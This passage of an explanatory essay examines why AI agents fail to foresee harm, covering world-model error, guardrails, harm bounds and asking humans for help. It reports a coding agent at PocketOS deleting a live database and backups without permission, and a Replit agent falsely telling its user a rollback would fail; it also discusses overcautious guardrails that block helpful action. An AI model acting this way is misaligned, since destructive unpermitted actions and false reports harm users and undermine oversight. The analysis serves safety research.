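| Delayed damage | Yes, such as a stove left on | Some, such as weakened security |
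| Harm through inaction | Only failing to deal with hazards in the agent's own task | No |
| False beliefs | No | Barely, such as a wrong total left in a spreadsheet |

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator models only changes caused by the agent. One of their 30 safety principles is to keep sharp objects away from people, but they test only whether agents mention this principle in advance, not whether agents follow it. OSGuard's checks on complete tasks cover the computer's files, settings and data, so they would not detect harm to a customer who needs a deleted file next week.

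### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers rely on. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

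To foresee the harm, a prediction made just before the call would have needed to include these facts:

- **The call would delete data.** The agent very likely had this information, since deletion was what the call did.
- **The data was live.** TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had production-level access. It could therefore probably have checked which database the running service used.
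- **The backups would go too.** This depended on how Railway's system worked. The agent would have needed to look it up or ask, because a command to delete a database doesn't reveal where the backups are.
- **Other people needed the data.** The agent could have inferred this from the purpose of the software.
- **It did not have permission.** When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, so it presumably had access to them beforehand. An explanation written afterwards is much weaker evidence of why it acted.

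The backups are the hardest item, but the agent didn't need to be sure about them. Suppose asking Crane would have delayed the work by 10 minutes. The outage lasted 1,800 minutes, so asking was worthwhile if the chance of causing it was above about 0.6%, even without counting the lost data. Predicting only that the backups might not survive would have been enough to justify stopping.

A forecast of permanent data loss would have been too pessimistic, but it would still have led to the right decision. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped restore data.

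Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback would not work, although he was able to recover the data. If he had believed the agent, its mistake about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Replit responded partly by automatically separating development databases from production ones. This protects live data even when the agent fails to foresee harm, so it seems a better first defence than relying on the agent's forecasts.

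### Outside the model's vocabulary

The agent at PocketOS could have asked about the backups because it had the concept of a backup. Some models can't represent the relevant harm at all. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses this problem for planners whose models consist of explicit statements such as "the door is open". In one example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner whose vocabulary includes oil can work out that cleaning a few squares would let the animals through. A planner without oil in its vocabulary would predict no harm from driving straight to the factory.

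A designer who builds a model by hand has to think about what it should contain, but someone who sets goals for a learned model may not know what it is missing. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) consider some incompleteness inevitable in any model of a complex setting.

More accurate predictions of what the model does represent don't fill the gap. Let *M* be the set of people in the model, and let $h_i$ be the harm to person *i*. The total harm is

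$$H=\sum_{i\in M}h_i+\sum_{i\notin M}h_i$$

Even a predictor that gets the first sum exactly right leaves out the second. Testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the omission, because the test compares predicted and actual values only for the people in the model. The same problem occurs when a model trained on a task treats an open gate and a closed one as the same.

An agent cannot foresee harm to people its model does not represent. A delivery robot waiting on a narrow pavement might model the customer and the traffic, but not the wheelchair user who has to go into the road to get past. Even if it predicts exactly when the customer will open the door, it will not predict the danger to her. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science usually considers only an agent and the person who gives it a goal, while the law of agency also includes the third parties that the agent deals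 with.

**Small effects that add up.** *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for other users. Suppose each query makes those users wait a thousandth of a second in total. An accurate model would predict that delay, and no sensible guardrail would block the query. But three million queries an hour would add up to 50 minutes of waiting. To detect this, the agent has to evaluate the whole hour of queries as one plan.

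*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about mistakes. A clerk who misreads a supplier's page places one bad order, whereas an agent might place forty before anyone checks.

An agent that predicts only its own effects can miss harms that several agents cause together. In an example from *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), several robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time and block it for people. If people can get past a single robot, each robot can correctly predict that its own trip wouldn't block the corridor. A robot can foresee the blockage only if its model includes the other robots' plans.

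**Changes in what people want.** Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith cite research on "user tampering", in which a recommender system changes people's opinions and preferences to keep them engaged. Suppose a reader wants local news and rates a feed of celebrity gossip 3 out of 10. After six months of that feed, she rates it 8. A model that predicts ratings might forecast the 8 exactly and count it as a 5-point improvement. By her original standard, the feed is still worth 3, and predicting her rating more accurately can't determine which standard to use.

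### What asking people adds

People may know about effects that the model cannot represent, but the agent has to ask in a way that lets them use this knowledge. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe a method that asks users which features of the situation are safe to change. It can only ask about features already in the model, so it would never ask about oil. Another method generates several different plans and lets the user choose. She can reject the direct route because she knows that the truck leaks, even though the planner's model doesn't include leaks. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise caution that this may take more human effort than is available.

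The agent also has to ask the right person at the right time. The delivery customer may not object to a robot that blocks somebody else's way. Each user of the slowed service might truthfully say that one more query doesn't bother them, so it would be better to ask the company that runs the service, which can see the total traffic. The agent should ask the reader what she wants from her news before six months of using the feed can change her answer.

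An agent can't consult people it doesn't know about, but they can still report harm afterwards if they have a way to do so. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but these people rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did. A phone number on the delivery robot would let the wheelchair user report what happened. Her call would come too late to keep her out of the road that day, but the designers would learn from it that they need to add other pavement users to the model.

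## Why learned world models mislead

A delivery robot whose model includes wheelchair users can represent the danger to them, but it still has to predict that danger correctly. Learned models make some mistakes much more often than others, and several of the common ones cause an agent to overlook harm.

### Errors accumulate

In a rollout, an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. The chance that it gets 20 steps right is

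$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

To get all 20 right 90% of the time, it would need to be right 99.5% of the time at each step.

Real errors are less regular than this. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models on simple simulated physics. MoSim's error started low and then grew exponentially, which the paper attributes to MoSim predicting each state only from the one before. The other three models' errors grew less, possibly because their predictions gradually depended less on the starting situation and more on general patterns in how objects move. When an object was spinning, the error shrank, probably because the object came to rest.

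Some models for robot arms can currently predict only a short time ahead. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a model that predicts two seconds ahead in up to 16 small steps with one that makes a single jump. The small steps were more accurate up to one second ahead, and the jump was more accurate from 1.5 seconds. Jumping lets fewer errors build up, but it doesn't show what happens in between, such as the arm brushing past someone's face.

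Other models stay accurate for longer. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100-step recordings of simulated robot tasks through three models. By the last step, one model's predictions were badly corrupted in all three examples, while those of the study's own model were less so. A review, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), concludes that several remedies reduce accumulating errors but none eliminates them.

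### Long rollouts in text

Language models can predict an environment accurately over whole tasks if it follows clear rules. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict how text environments respond to an agent's actions. They let agents complete tasks inside the model and replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column shows the success rate of these replays divided by the success rate of agents that worked in the real environment from the start.

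| Environment | Next response predicted exactly | Replay success relative to direct success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

TextWorld shows that an inexact prediction can still be good enough, because the same situation can be described in many ways. WebShop is harder because the model has to generate search results itself. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

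The model also worked less well for agents whose behaviour differed from its training data, which came from GPT-4o. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the training data came from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini. This matters for predicting harm because a clumsy or confused agent is presumably more likely to cause it.

In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the purchase first and buy only if the world model predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 checks it was 25.6%. The other six agents gained between 1 and 6 percentage points with up to two checks. The researchers think that repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour in ways the world model predicts badly. More checks may also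 give bad purchases more chances to pass. If the world model had a 10% chance of wrongly approving each bad purchase, independently each time, the chance of approving at least one would be 19% after two checks and 99.5% after 50.

### Choosing favours overestimates

A planner that compares many options tends to choose one that its model overrates. If ten actions are equally good and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

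Suppose ten routes past a person are each worth 0.90, and the agent's estimates of their worth have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-looking route will seem to be worth about 0.98. If waiting is worth 0.95 and the agent knows this exactly, it should wait, but it will choose a route 82% of the time. With only one route to consider, it would make this mistake 16% of the time.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in a simulated task where an agent must get through a door in a wall. In each round, the planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the world model predicted would end closest to the goal, and used them to generate the next round's sequences. After each round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator. The plans succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Between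 rounds 11 and 30, the plans' predicted outcomes kept improving while their actual outcomes got worse.

This happened in seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, where the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the final plan failed on at most 8% of those problems.

Rejecting plans that are predicted to lead to unfamiliar situations is an unreliable way to catch bad ones. The planner has already selected for predictions that look like success, so the predicted endings look normal. Scores for detecting bad plans from the model's predictions reached at most 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

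A different check worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the action taken between two successive predicted states, then penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

Running more rollouts of each option doesn't solve the problem in general. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) points out that extra rollouts reduce random variation in an estimate but not its bias. Penalising predicted harm doesn't solve it either, because the planner will then favour plans whose harm the model underestimates.

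### Few harms to learn from

To collect 100 examples of a harm that follows one action in 1,000, an agent has to act about 100,000 times and cause the harm 100 times. A clean record is also weak evidence that an action is safe. A robot that spills tea on 1% of its trips has about a 5% chance of making 300 trips without a spill.

Engineers train world models for robots mostly on successful attempts, so the models learn to predict success. In one test from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot tried and failed to lift a milk carton. Given the same actions, a video model generated a realistic video of the robot lifting the carton cleanly.

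In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in recordings of a simulated robot arm completing tasks, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. A robot world model rated 80% of 484 such failures as likely successes. Its average rating was only 0.003 higher for real successes than for failures, so besides being too optimistic, it barely distinguished the two.

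Further training on the altered recordings, with their true outcomes, reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained models. The model learned much more from failures made this way than from the same number of failures in the robot's ordinary attempts, with a gap in ratings of 0.124 compared with 0.014. This is probably because each altered recording starts from the same situation as a success, so the model can learn what difference the action made.

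The method also worked on a real robot arm that moved a cup, where the share of failures that looked like successes fell from 90% to 33%. However, it requires someone to carry out failures. This is acceptable with a cup or in a simulator, but not with a care robot, where a failure could mean dropping a patient.

Models trained on successes can still predict some failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a video model that produced realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target, after fine-tuning only on successes. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model misses a failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that a model can predict a robot's overall success rate fairly well and still be wrong about which failures occur or when. Such errors matter a great deal for preventing harm, because dropping a cup on someone's foot is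 much worse than dropping it in the sink.

### Most warnings are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false warnings when harm is rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail detects 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (99,900) | 4,995 | 94,905 |

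Only 80 of the 5,075 warnings (1.6%) are right. For half of them to be right, the guardrail could flag at most about 0.08% of harmless actions. Its accuracy is 95%, which is lower than the 99.9% of a guardrail that never warns. This is why Zhao and colleagues could find highly accurate forecasters that missed many of the risks, especially at longer horizons.

The same calculation applies to the improved model from Xu and colleagues. When a rating of 0.5 or less counted as a warning, the model flagged 70% of failures but also 38% of successes. In their test, where 29% of the sequences failed, about 43% of the warnings were correct. If only one sequence in 1,000 failed, about 0.2% of the warnings would be correct.

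A low share of correct warnings can be acceptable if each warning causes only a short pause and the harm is severe. But people who get 60 false alarms for every real one are likely to start clicking "continue" without reading.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

One remedy is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones, so the spread between them is a measure of uncertainty. A pessimistic agent can subtract a multiple of that spread from each action's score, or score the action by the worst prediction. If five models put the chance of spilling tea in a crowded corridor at 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 39%, an agent using the worst prediction would assume a 39% chance instead of the 10% average.

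*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls five models inadequate for long rollouts and uses 100. But models trained on the same data can share the same mistake. If the data include no examples of a weak grip failing, all 100 may predict a successful lift, and their agreement will make that prediction look certain.

A designer can also make a single model pessimistic. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards a failure that someone has described in words, if that failure is plausible given the robot's planned actions. This reveals failures that ordinary predictions often miss, but only if someone thinks of them first.

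### Feedback on imagined behaviour

People can also teach an agent about harm without anyone getting hurt, by judging behaviour that never happened. An early method is ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues published in 2019. It uses a world model to generate imagined behaviour, has a person rate it, and trains a reward model on the ratings before the agent acts in the real environment. It selects examples that have a very high or very low predicted reward, that are unlike anything the person has rated before, or that make an ensemble of reward models disagree. The high-reward examples can reveal behaviour that the reward model overrates. The researchers tested the method with simulated users on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game.

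ReQueST simulates dangerous situations instead of having the agent experience them, so it depends on the world model to show the danger. If the model shows a failed lift as a successful one, as in the milk carton test, the person will approve a movement that drops the carton.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked whether pessimism could come with a guarantee. Their guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. One of them is true, but it is not known which. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predict the data well. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

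The highest estimate from any theory would be a safe upper limit, but a useless one, since some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action. The guardrail therefore goes through the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. With $K_\alpha$ for the theories it keeps, *H* for harm and τ* for the true theory, the bound is

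$$P(H\mid\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau\in K_\alpha}P(H\mid\tau)$$

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, this holds for all actions at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a robot wants to push a trolley past a closed classroom door:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the room | 70% | 1% | 100% |
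| People leave it occasionally | 25% | 5% | 26% |
| A class is about to rush out | 5% | 60% | 5% |

With α at 0.1, the guardrail drops the last theory, and the bound is 5%. With α at 0.04, it keeps all three, and the bound is 60%. If the limit is 10%, the robot may go only in the first case. The theorem requires a much smaller α than either. If the true theory had a prior probability of 5% and the designer wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.0025.

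A simpler version applies when the data are independent observations from the same source. With enough of them, the guardrail needs only the theory with the highest product of probability and chance of harm. In the example, that is the rushing class. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

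Both versions rest on strong assumptions:

- The true theory must be on the list. If no theory includes the wheelchair user, the bound doesn't cover harm to her.
- The guardrail must calculate the probabilities correctly. In practice a neural network would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate. This is the selection problem again.
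- Someone must define harm and supply data about it. "Harm occurs" and "the sensors record harm" fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work, so the guardrail can't tell which of the two it has learned to predict.

An experiment tested the guardrail in a small game with ten possible actions. The rewards depended on a hidden pattern, and a reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the agent often set off the explosion. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At middle settings, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The experiment doesn't show much practical advantage over averaging, even in a game where the true theory was certain to be among those the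 guardrail considered.

The limit on harm also applies to each action separately. If each action carries a 10% risk of an explosion, an agent that takes 25 actions has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### Later work on the guarantee

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar guardrail as part of "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an action violates any plausible interpretation of a safety rule.

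In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on a different risk, that training produces a predictor that systematically hides danger. Before training, they group possible predictors by how badly each one fits the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

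They argue that *R* is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The bound also does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, so a predictor could satisfy it and still wrongly expect a weak grip to hold.

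### Why pessimism leads to inaction

Standing still usually has the most predictable result, so a pessimistic agent tends to prefer it. Suppose going round the vase has an average score of 0.9 across an ensemble of models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and standing still scores 0 in every model. If the agent subtracts five standard deviations from each average, going round scores 0.4 and the agent does it. If it subtracts ten, going round scores −0.1 and the agent stands still.

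Repeated checks have the same effect. If a guardrail wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, independently each time, only 36% of harmless 20-step tasks will finish without an interruption. Using the worst prediction from an ensemble is stricter still, because it flags an action whenever any model does. If each model independently flags 5% of harmless actions, an ensemble of five will flag 23% of them, and an ensemble of 100 will flag 99.4%. Real models' errors overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but adding models still makes the rule stricter.

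A pessimistic model may also miss few failures without distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones. On one set of longer tasks, the improved model from Xu and colleagues rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as likely failures.

In the exploding game, an agent whose guardrail blocked every action lost only further reward, but in a house, inaction can hurt people. Suppose a toddler is heading for the stairs and has a 60% chance of falling if the robot does nothing. If the robot closes the gate, it has a 5% chance of pinching her fingers. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop the robot from closing the gate.

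The 2026 guardrail from Bengio and colleagues avoids this mistake by comparing the harm from acting with the harm from abstaining. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}-\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}\approx-3.3$$

Closing the gate is safer than doing nothing, so the result is negative and the guardrail allows it. But this treats a pinched finger and a fall downstairs as the same harm, and the designer would need to weight them differently. The comparison also requires predicting well what will happen if the robot does nothing. A guardrail can only permit a rescue, so another part of the agent has to propose it.

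### Asking when unsure

An agent can also ask someone instead of refusing, if it can tell when it needs to. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) had a robot compare its observations with its model's predictions. Their "surprise index" is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the model gave arriving on time a probability of 70%, arriving late 25% and getting stuck 5%, then the index is 0.05 for arriving late and 0 for getting stuck. When the index falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of its task again and can report its new confidence to a supervisor. This catches a model that has started to fail, but only after something unexpected has happened.

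Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent must ask a mentor for help when some mistakes are irreparable. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

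The result is much better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, in a precise mathematical sense, and if an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then ask the mentor for help less and less often, while its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's shrinks towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also describes an agent that does nearly as well as its mentor while gradually becoming self-sufficient.

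These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so the agent will repeat any harm the mentor fails to notice. They also hold only if the mentor answers before the agent has to act. When a toddler is two steps from the stairs, the robot can't wait for a reply, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do in the meantime.
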